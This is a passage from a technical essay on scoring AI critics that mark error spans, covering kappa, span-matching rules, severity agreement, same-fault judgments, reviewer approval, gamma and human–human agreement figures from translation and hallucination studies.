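The human called 62.5 percent of the errors major and the critic 75 percent. If their labels were unrelated, they would both say "major" for 0.625 × 0.75 ≈ 0.47 of the pairs and both say "minor" for 0.375 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09. Expected agreement is therefore 0.56, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.625 - 0.5625}{1 - 0.5625} \approx 0.14$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so this critic's agreement is only slightly better than chance. Even that is uncertain with 40 pairs, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The table is more informative than kappa about what went wrong. The critic rated 20 of the 25 major errors as major but only 5 of the 15 minor errors as minor, so it tends to exaggerate severity.

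Kappa needs a fixed set of items that both sides have labeled. *LLMs as Span Annotators* rejects it for comparing freely chosen spans for this reason, since two annotators may mark different numbers of spans in different places. Matched pairs provide the fixed set, but they leave out every error that the critic missed. Adding the unmatched spans to the table shows how much is missing:

| | Critic: major | Critic: minor | No matching flag |
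|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: major** | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| **Human: minor** | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| **No matching human span** | 20 | 15 | – |

In this example, the human marked 35 major errors and 50 minor ones. The critic found 71 percent of the major errors and 30 percent of the minor ones, so most of the 40 pairs involve major errors even though most errors in the reference are minor. The minor errors it found may also be the more conspicuous ones, which are easier to mistake for major errors. The kappa of 0.14 applies to the errors this critic found and could differ for the rest.

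The matching rule also affects kappa. Suppose the critic's flag ran far beyond the error for 8 of the 10 minor errors it called major. A rule that accepts any overlap would keep those pairs, but an IoU threshold might reject them. If it did, the remaining 32 pairs would have an agreement of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.45, even though the critic's labels were the same. Reports of kappa should therefore state the matching rule and the number of pairs. The rule should also ignore severity when it chooses between possible partners, since preferring partners with the same label would inflate agreement.

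### One mistake counted twice

Some scores accept a match only if both the location and the label are right. In *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, Ortmann (2022) criticizes these scores for penalizing the same error twice. A span in the right place with the wrong label counts as a false alarm, because no human span has that label there, and the human's span also counts as missed.

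Requiring severities to agree can give a critic a higher score for missing an error than for finding it and misjudging its severity. This happens in the version of the bridge example in which the critic calls "entirely" major. If any overlap counts as a match when the severities agree, only the date matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. If the critic had not flagged "entirely" at all, recall would still be 1/2, but precision would rise to 1/2 and F1 to 0.50.

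Ortmann avoids the double penalty by adding error types for wrong labels and wrong boundaries, so that each annotation counts only once. If exact boundaries and matching labels are required, the usual method would find five mistakes (three false alarms and two misses) in this version of the bridge example. Ortmann's method would find three: a flag on the date with the wrong boundaries, a flag on "entirely" with the wrong boundaries and label, and a false alarm on "The bridge". She also proposes ways to calculate precision, recall and F1 from the new types. She applied the method to recognizing names and to two kinds of grammatical analysis, so using it for error spans is an extension, but the double penalty arises in the same way.

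Half credit also reduces the penalty for a wrong severity label. Under the WMT 2025 score, the critic that labels "entirely" a major error gets 0.30, but it would get 0.18 if it had not flagged the word.

Scores that require the right label are still useful alongside scores that ignore it. *LLMs as Span Annotators* calls these "hard" and "soft" F1 and reports the difference between them. The only categories in its translation task are major and minor, so the difference there measures disagreement about severity. The difference needs to be read relative to the soft score, because a 10-point drop from a soft F1 of 20 means half of the score came from spans with the wrong label, while the same drop from 60 means a sixth did.

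### Precision on major errors

Severity matters most when a program acts on it, for example by rejecting any text with a major error. The user then needs to know how often a major flag is right. Of the critic's 50 major flags in the table with unmatched spans, 20 matched major errors, 10 matched minor errors and 20 matched no error.

Precision on major errors is therefore 20 / 50 = 0.40 if only major errors count as correct, and 30 / 50 = 0.60 if any error counts. The stricter figure suits the program that rejects texts, because a minor error doesn't justify rejection. The looser one suits a reader who will check each flag and judge its severity. Recall is 20 / 35 = 0.57 if the critic must label a major error as major, and 25 / 35 = 0.71 if any label counts.

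A critic can raise its precision on major errors by labeling only the most obvious cases as major, so papers should report recall on major errors as well. They should also specify which of the two a score measures, since both could reasonably go by the same name.

### How far people agree on severity

The human labels in all these scores depend on how the guidelines define severity, and the definitions differ. WMT (2025) called an error minor if it did not affect meaning or usability. A year later, WMT described minor errors as imperfections that leave the "core message" intact. The phrase "entirely by tolls" changes the meaning of the bridge sentence, since the state also paid, but the core message that tolls paid for a bridge is arguably intact. The human's label of minor therefore fits the later definition better, although that definition also lists incorrect information as an example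 of a major error.

*SiniticMTError* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025), a set of annotated translations into Chinese languages, shows how debatable a single severity label can be. It defines a major error as one that significantly changes the meaning of the sentence. In its sample entry, a translation of "The weather is beautiful today" adds "I think", and the addition is labeled major, though another annotator could easily consider it harmless. The annotators also reviewed each other's work and discussed discrepancies. That should make the labels more consistent, but agreement measured after such discussions would overstate how often people agree independently.

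Figures for human agreement on severity alone are scarce. Lavie and colleagues compare two sets of human annotations for 14 language pairs. The error rates were 33.56 and 32.48 percent, and the rates of major errors were 18.54 and 16.95 percent. These totals would be just as close if the two sets had marked different errors as major. The average human–human score, with half credit for the wrong severity, was 47.48 percent. If severity were ignored, the score could in principle be anywhere from 47.48 to about 95 percent, so the published average doesn't show how much of the disagreement is about severity and how much is about location.

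More direct evidence comes from speech translation. Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026), in *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, had a Czech and a German annotator mark the same translations twice, a month apart. They scored the second round, and two models, against the first round, with and without severity. The last column applies the half-credit formula to their F1 scores, which are percentages.

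| Language and annotator or critic | F1 without severity | F1 with severity | Shared text with the wrong severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| German: same person, second round | 55.5 | 52.5 | about 11% |
| German: Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.1 | 27.8 | about 15% |
| German: XCOMET-XL | 30.5 | 20.5 | about 66% |
| Czech: same person, second round | 71.9 | 72.8 | – |
| Czech: Qwen2.5-Omni | 29.9 | 24.0 | about 39% |
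| Czech: XCOMET-XL | 38.7 | 31.8 | about 36% |

On the German translations, the two models locate errors about equally well, but XCOMET assigns the wrong severity far more often. Part of that difference may be due to the labels, because the annotators used categories that XCOMET doesn't have, and the researchers counted redundant words, such as a translated false start, as major errors.

The last column is only a rough guide. The Czech annotator's score is higher with severity than without it, which would be impossible if only the credit for mismatches had changed. The two scores probably count overlapping spans differently. Each language had only one annotator and 37 segments. People also probably agree with their own earlier judgments more than with someone else's.

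Even so, if an annotator changes the severity of about a tenth of the text they mark twice, as the German result suggests, a critic that disagrees with the reference on a tenth of the shared text may be judging severity as well as the reference can measure. Qwen's 15 percent disagreement is not clearly worse than that on so small a sample, but the annotator's inconsistency can't explain XCOMET's 66 percent.

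Researchers who need a firmer limit can ask a second annotator to assign only severities to the reference spans, without seeing the original labels. Every error then has two human severity labels, so kappa can be computed without a rule for matching spans. Giving the critic the same task would show whether it judges severity poorly or mainly has trouble finding the errors.

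## Checking that the critique and the human mean the same error

A critic can get full credit for marking the right span even if it describes the wrong error. Suppose a critic marks "1932" in the bridge sentence and says that years should be spelled out. The human marked the same span because the bridge opened in 1934. A writer who followed the critic would change "1932" to "nineteen thirty-two" and leave the year wrong.

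A critique can also identify the same error as the reference while quoting different text. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a logic puzzle. A small language model wrongly concluded that one character's statement was false, and the reference marked the sentence where it did so. The critic, GPT-5.2, quoted the sentence before it and conclusions that followed, so none of its flagged text overlapped the reference. But GPT-5.2 identified the same error in its explanation, where it pointed out that the statement was always true.

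### Same-fault judgments

Judges can check this directly by reading the text, both spans and both explanations, then deciding whether the explanations describe the same error. One workable test is whether the smallest correction that fixes one error also fixes the other. For example, a human may mark "1932" because the correct year is 1934, while the critique marks it because years should be spelled out. Changing "1932" to "1934" fixes only the error the human marked, so the two errors are different.

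This check requires a reason for every reference span. ESA spans have none, and MQM's categories are a weak substitute. In *JuICE*, people sorted errors into eight categories after seeing each span and its explanation, and their agreement was a kappa of only 0.59. Two people can therefore put the same error in different categories, and one category can easily cover different errors. It is better to have annotators write a short explanation or correction when they mark the error.

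Judges also shouldn't know which explanation came from the critic. JuICE used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite all explanations in a consistent English format, which would help hide who wrote each one in a test like this. In a check of 200 rewritten annotations, 2 had added details and none had factual errors.

The next step is to choose which pairs to judge. JuICE considered only pairs whose spans overlapped. Gemini then judged whether the two errors in each pair had the same underlying cause, and was instructed to treat them as different if the explanations described different problems, even when the spans were identical. The developers checked 50 of these pairs by hand and found no mistakes, though with a sample that small the error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Judging only overlapping pairs would have excluded the logic puzzle, so it's safer to include pairs from nearby sentences,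 or every pair if the outputs are short. The bridge sentence has three flags and two human spans, which makes six pairs.

The verdicts can then replace position matches in the usual formulas. In the earlier example with 10 marked errors and 8 flags, 6 flags matched by position. If judges find that 5 of those 6 pairs name the same fault, precision falls from 0.75 to 0.63, recall from 0.60 to 0.50 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.56. Reporting both sets of scores shows that the critic misunderstood one of the six errors it located.

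### How JuICE chose its overlap threshold

Judging every pair takes a lot of work, so researchers may prefer to judge some pairs and use the results to choose a rule that takes less work to apply. JuICE did this with a language model, Gemma 4 31B, as the judge. Every critic in the test had to give a reason for each flagged span. The judge compared a critic's span and reason with a span and reason from the reference, and decided whether both pointed to the same cultural or linguistic problem.

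The developers then tried a range of thresholds for IoU (the number of words in both spans divided by the number in either). For each critic, they found the threshold at which the overlap rule best reproduced Gemma's verdicts. The median of these thresholds was 0.2. At that value, the F1 between the overlap rule and Gemma's verdicts had a mean of 0.79 and a median of 0.80 across the critics.

These are some of the scores at the chosen threshold:

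| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

With an agreement of 0.79, many matches can still be wrong. If precision and recall were both 0.79, 21 of every 100 pairs that the overlap rule accepted would describe different faults, and the rule would miss 21 of every 100 pairs that describe the same fault. These two kinds of mistake can cancel out in the total, so the best critic's F1 of 0.51 may be about right even if many individual matches are wrong. No IoU threshold can reject the match for the complaint about spelling out "1932", because its span has an IoU of 1 with the human's.

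Gemma was also one of the critics being tested, and the paper reports no comparison of its same-error judgments with human ones. This probably has little effect on the ranking, since stricter thresholds lowered the scores but mostly kept the critics in the same order. Anyone who uses the method should have people judge a sample of the pairs and choose a new threshold for each kind of text.

### Approving flags and marking errors independently

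An easier check is to show people the critic's flags and have them approve or reject each one. Wang and colleagues did this for TEXT2GRAD, the training method that rewards and penalizes marked spans. They randomly sampled 100 cases from each of three datasets. Three annotators with expertise in the field judged whether each critique was accurate, and whether its good and poor spans were correct and justified by the critique.

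The results look very different from the precision and recall that the same paper reports for tokens in poor spans:

| Type of output | Approved by people | Precision, poor tokens | Recall, poor tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 86% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Answers to general questions | 82% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Code | 94% | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues don't explicitly say who made the labels used to calculate precision and recall. GPT-4o is the only source of span labels they describe, and they trained the reward model to imitate it, so these figures apparently measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

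It is also unclear what produced the spans that the annotators approved. Wang and colleagues attribute the approval rates to the reward model in their evaluation, but to the annotation process that uses GPT-4o in their discussion of limitations. If the second attribution is correct, the table compares two different critics.

Even a single critic can have a high approval rate and low recall. Suppose 100 answers contain four errors each, and a critic flags one passage in each answer. If people approve 82 of the 100 flags, the approval rate is 82 percent, but recall is only 82 / 400, or 20.5 percent. People who only review flags have no reason to look for the other 318 errors.

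The span counts for general questions show that omissions were common. The labels contained 812 poor spans, and the reward model produced 528. Even if each of the model's spans had matched a different labeled span, the model would have missed 284, or 35 percent.

Approval can also exceed precision for good reasons. GPT-4o was asked for only the most important phrases, so a reviewer would approve a valid complaint about a lesser fault, but it would count as a false alarm when compared with the labels. Token precision also drops when a flag includes extra words, which a reviewer may not mind.

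A judge comparing two critics can also overlook the errors they miss. Wang and colleagues trained a second reward model on labels that GPT-4o had written without reasoning first. On general questions, a GPT-4o judge preferred the original model's spans in 53 percent of comparisons and the second model's in 38 percent. But the original model's recall on poor tokens was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for the second. The original also had the lower F1, at 0.30 against 0.37, if the researchers scored both models against the same labels. The judge's instructions covered the precision and specificity of the spans but not missed errors.

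JuICE combines independent marking with approval. Two native speakers marked each answer separately, and so did Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each speaker then reviewed the other's marks and the models' marks. An error entered the reference only if all of its reviewers agreed.

Depending on the country and language, reviewers approved 84 to 91 percent of Gemini's marks and 86 to 93 percent of GPT's, but only 64 to 87 percent of the marks made by people. These rates do not by themselves show that the two models were better annotators than the native speakers. In the later test, no critic found more than 48 percent of the errors that people had marked themselves, even though the critics included newer models from both families.

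The highest F1 against those human-marked errors was 0.26, about half the best score on the full reference. Part of that drop is artificial, because the smaller reference leaves out genuine errors that only the models found, so correctly flagging one counts as a false alarm. The full reference may instead inflate the scores of critics that resemble the two models that helped build it.

It is probably best to measure recall against independent marks alone and to count reviewer approval only toward precision. In the example with 8 flags and 10 marked errors, 2 flags matched no marked error. If reviewers approve one of them, the annotators missed an error, and precision rises from 6/8 to 7/8. Recall should stay at 6/10, because adding the error the critic found to the reference would inflate recall to 7/11 ≈ 0.64.

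### Whether a good explanation wins approval

A reviewer may also approve a bad flag because the explanation sounds convincing. In JuICE, reviewers approved the models' flags more often than people's in all seven combinations of country and language, which is consistent with this possibility.

Another possible reason is that the models concentrated more than people did on errors that are easy to verify, such as false facts and bad grammar. Reviewers are probably more likely to dispute errors that require cultural interpretation, which made up 24 percent of GPT's marks, 39 percent of Gemini's and 46.5 percent of people's. Neither JuICE nor Wang and colleagues varied the explanations while keeping the spans the same, so we can't separate persuasion from accuracy in their figures.

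Maniparambil and colleagues used a control that could help. They had two language models judge whether flagged sentences in solutions to logic and math problems were wrong. For a quarter of the flags, they substituted another sentence from a similar position in the solution but kept the original explanation. A judge that accepts the flag on the substitute has relied on a plausible explanation over the evidence in the sentence. The same control would work with human reviewers.

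The results could also be used to correct an approval rate. If reviewers approve a share *s* of correct flags and a share *d* of decoys, and the share of the critic's flags that is correct is *p*, then the overall approval rate is

$$a = ps + (1-p)d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{a-d}{s-d}$$

Suppose the approval rate is 86 percent and reviewers approve every correct flag but also 30 percent of the decoys. Then (0.86 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 80 percent of the flags are correct. If reviewers approved 50 percent of the decoys, the figure would be 72 percent. The correction assumes that reviewers approve the critic's own mistakes as often as they approve decoys. This may be optimistic, since an explanation written for one sentence may fit another badly, which would make decoys easier to reject.

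A simpler precaution is to ask reviewers what, if anything, is wrong with the marked words before showing them the critic's explanation. The highlight still hints at an error, but reviewers have to identify it without the critic's argument.

### Critiques without their quotations or reasons

Maniparambil and colleagues also tested what a critique's quotations and reasons each contribute. They studied self-distillation, a training method in which a model writes a solution, then scores its own tokens with extra information in the prompt, such as a correct solution. The scores can guide training only if they change where the solution goes wrong.

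The researchers measured two effects of the extra information. The localization effect is how much the model's predictions for the next token change. The correction effect is the change in the log-probability of the tokens the model originally wrote, which should fall after an error. For each solution, they compared the effect after the first error with the effect after correct sentences:

$$Z = \frac{x_{\text{error}} - \bar{x}_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

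Here *x*<sub>error</sub> is the average effect over the 20 tokens that follow the faulty sentence. The other two terms are the mean and standard deviation of that average after correct sentences. A useful critique has a positive *Z* for localization and a negative *Z* for correction.

Any critique in the prompt might change the model's predictions. The researchers therefore used a critique of an answer to a different problem as a placebo and subtracted its effect. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results were as follows, with localization before the slash and correction after it:

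| Extra information in the prompt | Logic puzzles | Math, levels 5–7 | Math, levels 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 / +0.11 | +0.14 / −0.14 | +0.07 / +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 / −0.62 | +0.99 / −0.90 | +0.78 / −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 / −0.07 | +0.25 / −0.14 | +0.18 / −0.07 |

The correct solution had little effect at the errors, but GPT-5.2's critiques had a clear effect there, even though GPT-5.2 had seen the same solution. The researchers then removed one part of these critiques at a time. Removing the quotations weakened the localization effect on every task. Removing the reasons left that effect largely unchanged but substantially reduced the correction effect, which could disappear or reverse when the scoring model was larger.

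For a model that uses a critique, then, the quotation mainly indicates where to react and the reason indicates what to change. This is a good reason to score the two separately, but it is weaker evidence that the critic located the errors correctly, because a scoring model would probably react to a quoted sentence even if that sentence were right. The placebo, a critique of another answer, can't rule this out because it quotes nothing from the solution being scored.

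Location accuracy was lower. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a marked error in 57 to 67 percent of the wrong solutions, depending on the task. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18 to 21 percent of its own solutions. Both ranges overstate accuracy because each critique could list up to five errors. In one self-critique of a math solution, Qwen correctly explained why the answer should have been 1, but it quoted the final answer and a line from its own instructions instead of a faulty step. That critique would have passed a same-fault check based on the reasons alone.

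The reference spans in these experiments came from models. For Qwen's solutions, a DeepSeek model proposed the errors, and the *Z* scores used only those that both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted. GPT-5.2 therefore helped choose the errors used to test its own critiques.

Maniparambil and colleagues repeated the analysis on ProcessBench, a set of math solutions in which people marked the wrong steps. The correct solution again produced neither effect. Critiques produced the localization effect for both models that had written the solutions, and the correction effect appeared once the researchers excluded the tokens that the critiques quoted. Quoting a phrase in the prompt may raise the probability the model gives it, which would hide the correction. These results support the main comparison using human labels, but the reported split between quotations and reasons comes from the model-labeled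 problems. All of this evidence comes from logic and math, where solutions have checkable steps, so it may not apply to essays or advice.

### Complaints without a clear span

Omissions and similar complaints are hard to compare by position. In one JuICE example, an answer lists minority religions in Indonesia but leaves out Confucianism and Catholicism, and the reference span is the list.

The six best critics in JuICE found only 19 to 31 percent of such omissions. Misplaced boundaries can't fully explain this, because recall was similarly low, at 10 to 31 percent, when critics only had to decide whether a given sentence contained an error.

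*EnGRICH* offers a way to compare these complaints by content. It describes how to train a reward model that chooses between two responses and explains its choice. A language model first turns a human critique into keypoints, which are the points a well-founded critique should cover. A verifier, also a language model, then labels each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If *m* keypoints are matched, *u* are missing and *e* are incorrect, then

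$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

Suppose a human critique of a longer text about the bridge makes five points, one of which is that the text never mentions the state's contribution. A critic covers three of the points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5 and its F1 is 0.67.

Unlike span precision, this precision ignores complaints that aren't among the keypoints. If the critic also made four false complaints, its F1 would still be 0.67. That may be tolerable in training, where EnGRICH gives this reward only to critiques that lead to the correct choice of response, but a test that used this score would miss the false complaints. Researchers can split the critique into single complaints and have people check those that match no keypoint. Counting the four false complaints would lower precision to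 3/8 and F1 to 0.46.

For a test, the keypoints should come from a human critique of the same output. Only 12,000 of EnGRICH's 60,000 training examples have human critiques, and a trained model writes keypoints for the others. This is sensible when training data is scarce, but a score based on those keypoints partly measures agreement with the model that wrote them. A language model also produced the labels used to train the verifier, so people should check a sample of the verifier's verdicts. A critic can match a keypoint without pointing to any text, so evaluations should report keypoint and localization scores separately.

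## Measuring how far people agree on error spans

Every localization score described so far treats one set of human marks as correct. A second careful reader would probably mark some of the text differently, and a critic that agreed with that reader would lose points. To judge a critic's score, researchers need to know how closely two people agree when they mark the same outputs independently.

Suppose a second annotator marks the bridge sentence without seeing the first annotator's spans:

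| First annotator | Second annotator | Shared characters |
|---|---|---|
| "1932" | "in 1932" | 4 |
| "entirely by tolls" | "entirely" | 8 |
| no mark | "paid" | 0 |

The second annotator marked "paid" because the sentence should say "paid for". The first annotator either overlooked this or didn't think it was worth marking, so the two disagree about whether there is an error. In the other two rows, they noticed the same error and disagree only about where it begins or ends.

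### Whether there is an error and where it ends

A human–human score is the localization score that one annotator gets when another annotator's spans serve as the reference. Scoring the second annotator against the first with several matching rules helps to separate the two kinds of disagreement:

| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap, one to one | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
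| MPP | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the mark on "paid" keeps the any-overlap F1 below 1. The drop to 0.61 under MPP comes from mismatched span boundaries. If the annotators swap roles, precision and recall swap too, but F1 stays the same.

*The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) makes this comparison on contributions to citizen consultations, in which annotators marked passages that each form one unit of an argument. The micro-averaged F1 was 0.72 when two spans matched if each covered at least half of the other, and 0.42 when their boundaries had to be identical. About 58 percent of the matched pairs (0.42 / 0.72) therefore had identical boundaries. The gap between 0.72 and 1 is harder to interpret because it includes both passages that only one person marked and pairs that overlapped by less than half.

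One way to measure agreement without depending on span boundaries is to check whether both annotators marked something in the same segment. Kocmi and colleagues had two groups annotate the same English–German translations with ESA and compared the groups segment by segment. When one annotator had marked an error in a segment, the other had also marked something there 66.6 percent of the time. For major errors, the figure was 84.8 percent.

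### Why Cohen's kappa doesn't fit freely chosen spans

Kappa requires a fixed set of items, which matched pairs provide but freely chosen spans do not. In the bridge sentence, one person marked two spans and the other marked three, and nobody can count the spans that both decided not to mark.

Researchers could treat each of the sentence's 57 characters as an item that is either marked or unmarked. Both annotators marked 12 characters and neither marked 29, so they agree on 41. Observed agreement is 0.72 and chance agreement is 0.54, so kappa is 0.38. If the sentence is part of a 1,000-character text and neither annotator marks anything else, kappa rises to 0.59, although the spans are the same.

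The character-overlap F1 is 0.60 in both cases because it ignores text that nobody marked. Kappa approaches F1 as the amount of unmarked text grows, so it adds little for long texts with few errors. For short texts, kappa depends heavily on how much correct text surrounds the errors. Kappa also treats neighboring characters as separate decisions, although an annotator who marks a word makes only one.

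Kappa does work when researchers fix the units in advance. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studies how language models respond to false claims in users' questions. Two native speakers of each of five languages labeled phrases that contradict or affirm the claim, such as "is incorrect" or "excellent and insightful". Kappa for whole lines of the responses, which are fixed units, ranged from 0.80 in German to 0.89 in Yoruba. Agreement on lines doesn't show whether the two people marked the same words.

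### How gamma works

Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier proposed gamma in 2015 for tasks in which annotators decide both how many spans to mark and where to put them. Gamma aligns the annotators' spans, measures how much the aligned spans differ, and compares that difference with the difference expected by chance. The documentation for pygamma-agreement, an open-source program that computes gamma, describes the calculation.

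The program first puts each span into exactly one group, with at most one span from each annotator in a group. If a group has no span from an annotator, an "empty unit" takes the missing span's place, so "paid" is grouped with an empty unit.

Each group then receives a disorder value. For two spans *u* and *v*, the disorder due to position is

$$d_{\text{pos}}(u,v) = \left(\frac{|\text{start}(u) - \text{start}(v)| + |\text{end}(u) - \text{end}(v)|}{|u| + |v|}\right)^2 \Delta_\emptyset$$

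where |*u*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the spans and Δ<sub>∅</sub> is the disorder of a span without a partner. With Δ<sub>∅</sub> = 1, the bridge sentence gives these values:

| Group | Difference at both ends | Combined length | Disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" and "in 1932" | 3 | 11 | 0.07 |
| "entirely by tolls" and "entirely" | 9 | 25 | 0.13 |
| "paid" and an empty unit | – | – | 1.00 |

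The mean disorder is 0.40, and most of it comes from the error that only one person marked. Because the fraction is squared, small boundary differences add little to the disorder. The program searches for the alignment with the lowest disorder, which is the obvious one here.

To estimate chance agreement, the program generates random annotations based on the real ones, finds the best alignment for each random version, and averages their disorders. Gamma is then

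$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\delta_{\text{best}}}{\delta_{\text{random}}}$$

where δ<sub>best</sub> is the disorder of the best real alignment and δ<sub>random</sub> is the random average. If δ<sub>random</sub> were 0.80 for the bridge sentence, gamma would be 1 − 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. Identical annotations have a gamma of 1, and annotations that agree no better than the random ones have a gamma of about 0. Negative values are possible.

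Gamma can also take labels into account. The combined disorder of two spans is

$$d(u,v) = \alpha \, d_{\text{pos}}(u,v) + \beta \, d_{\text{cat}}(u,v)$$

where *d*<sub>cat</sub> is 0 if the categories agree and, by default, Δ<sub>∅</sub> if they differ. The weights α and β set the importance of position and category. If both are 1 and the second annotator calls "entirely" a major error, the disorder of that pair rises from 0.13 to 1.13. A wrong severity would then cost more than an unmatched span. Researchers can avoid this by giving minor and major a smaller distance, such as 0.5, or by lowering β.

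The weights differ between programs and studies. GitMA, a tool for annotation projects, uses α = 3, β = 1 and Δ<sub>∅</sub> = 0.01 by default, according to its *Metrics* documentation. With α = 3 and matching severities, the disorder of the bridge sentence would be 0.54 times Δ<sub>∅</sub>, compared with 0.40 times Δ<sub>∅</sub> when α = 1. The random disorder would change too, so gamma could rise or fall. Under these formulas, Δ<sub>∅</sub> does not affect gamma, because it multiplies every term and cancels out in the division. A paper that reports gamma should state α, β and the distances between categories.

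The calculation becomes slow with many annotators. Two people with ten spans each produce 100 possible pairs, but five such people produce 100,000 possible groups, and the program has to repeat the search for every random sample.

There is also no settled way to estimate chance agreement for spans, and the field has no widely adopted chance-corrected measure (*Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation*, 2024). Another approach is boundary edit distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one person's boundaries into another's. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes it as more robust than gamma for dividing discourse or dialogue into segments. It suits error spans less well, because a list of boundaries doesn't by itself record which segments are errors.

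### When one annotator marks nothing

Gamma is undefined if either person left the output unmarked, so researchers have to skip those outputs, which can hide disagreement about whether an output contains any errors. Suppose two people mark the same single span in each of five outputs, and in five others the first person marks one error while the second marks nothing. Gamma is 1 wherever it is defined, even though the annotators disagree on half of the outputs. The micro-averaged F1 across all ten is 0.67.

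The problem is serious for translations, many of which contain few errors. In the translation data of *LLMs as Span Annotators*, people left 66 percent of the outputs unmarked, so gamma could cover at most 34 percent. A report should give the number of skipped outputs and the number of those that only one person left unmarked, because skipping an output hides a disagreement if only one person marked errors but an agreement if neither did.

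### Agreement on translation errors

Perrella and colleagues report human–human scores, as percentages, for four sets of translations that three people had annotated with MQM. They used one annotation of each translation as the reference and scored the other two against it with micro-averaged MPP, ignoring severity.

| Translations | Human annotation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
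| English–German, 2022 | 1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| | 2 | 39.2 | 43.6 | 41.3 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 1 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| | 2 | 36.0 | 25.7 | 30.0 |
| English–German, 2023 | 1 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| | 2 | 39.0 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 1 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 39.8 |
| | 2 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 42.1 |

Two people could get an F1 of 40 percent by finding exactly the same errors but marking very different amounts of text, or by marking identical boundaries for the errors they share and disagreeing about all the others. The score therefore doesn't mean that they found 40 percent of the same errors. Human scores that count any overlap as a match would help to distinguish these cases, but Perrella and colleagues don't report them. In the English–Chinese figures, precision is higher than recall for both annotations, which suggests that the reference annotators marked more errors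 than the other two.

Each numbered annotation comes from a pool of people, so annotation 1 may come from different people for different translations. The scores therefore describe typical agreement between two members of the pools and can't show whether a particular person is unusually strict or careless.

Perrella and colleagues excluded the WMT 2025 ESA data because the same person may have annotated a translation twice, which could inflate agreement. This is one reason for caution about the higher average of 47.48 percent that WMT published for human annotations that year. WMT's different matching rule and its half credit for severity are also reasons for caution.

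Kocmi and colleagues' overlap figures show how much agreement depends on the number of marks. When annotators marked the same translations again two months later, only 29.3 percent of the errors overlapped with their own earlier marks. Between different groups, 50.2 percent overlapped. The caption labels these results as ESA, but the text and error categories suggest they are from MQM.

People appeared to agree more with strangers than with themselves, probably because the comparison between groups used an earlier WMT campaign, which had 3.37 marked errors per segment, compared with 0.53 in the new one. A span is more likely to overlap a marked error when there are about six times as many of them.

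The overlap also depends on the direction of the comparison. The WMT annotations covered 93 percent of the spans from Kocmi and colleagues' ESA campaign, but the ESA annotations covered only 29 percent of the WMT spans. Both figures may be somewhat too high because they count segments with no spans to cover as 100 percent. A human–human score should include both precision and recall, because overlap measured in one direction can make two very different annotations look almost identical.

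### Agreement on hallucinations

Mu-SHROOM, the set of model outputs with marked hallucinations, has many more annotators per text. Belikova and Rykov analyzed 154 English outputs with 1,665 sets of spans, or about 11 annotators per output. They found that 22.3 percent of pairs were nested, meaning that one person's marks lay inside the other's. This figure leaves out pairs in which the marks were identical or either person marked nothing.

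Counting all 1,665 sets gives at least 8,180 possible pairs, so the 1,403 nested pairs are at most about 17 percent of the total. Nesting is a common form of disagreement, but most differing pairs disagree in another way, such as by overlapping only partly or marking different claims.

In Belikova and Rykov's test with a held-out annotator, the score depends on whether the reference is the majority or the union of the other people's marks. Suppose ten people mark the wrong date in the bridge sentence. Six mark "1932", three mark "in 1932" and one marks "opened in 1932". The majority reference is "1932", and the union is "opened in 1932". A held-out annotator who marks "1932" matches the majority reference exactly but only part of the union.

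On the real data, replacing the majority with the union lowered character-overlap F1 only from 0.65 to 0.57, but it lowered exact-match F1 from 0.29 to 0.07. People therefore agreed fairly well about which text was wrong, but their spans seldom had the same boundaries as everyone else's marks combined.

These scores probably don't show how well two individuals agree. A majority leaves out text that only one or two people marked, so it should be easier to match than a single person with unusual habits. The scores also depend on how the outputs are combined. When Belikova and Rykov pooled the outputs instead of averaging the score of each output, character IoU was almost the same for both references (0.455 for the majority and 0.461 for the union).

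### Agreement on other kinds of text

*LLMs as Span Annotators* includes a small test on texts that language models had generated from data, such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions. Seven of the researchers each marked the errors in the same 12 outputs. Their average F1 was 0.44 and their average gamma 0.40, even though they knew the guidelines well because their team had written them. However, F1 counted spans as matching only if annotators also gave them the same error category, out of six, so agreement on location alone was probably higher.

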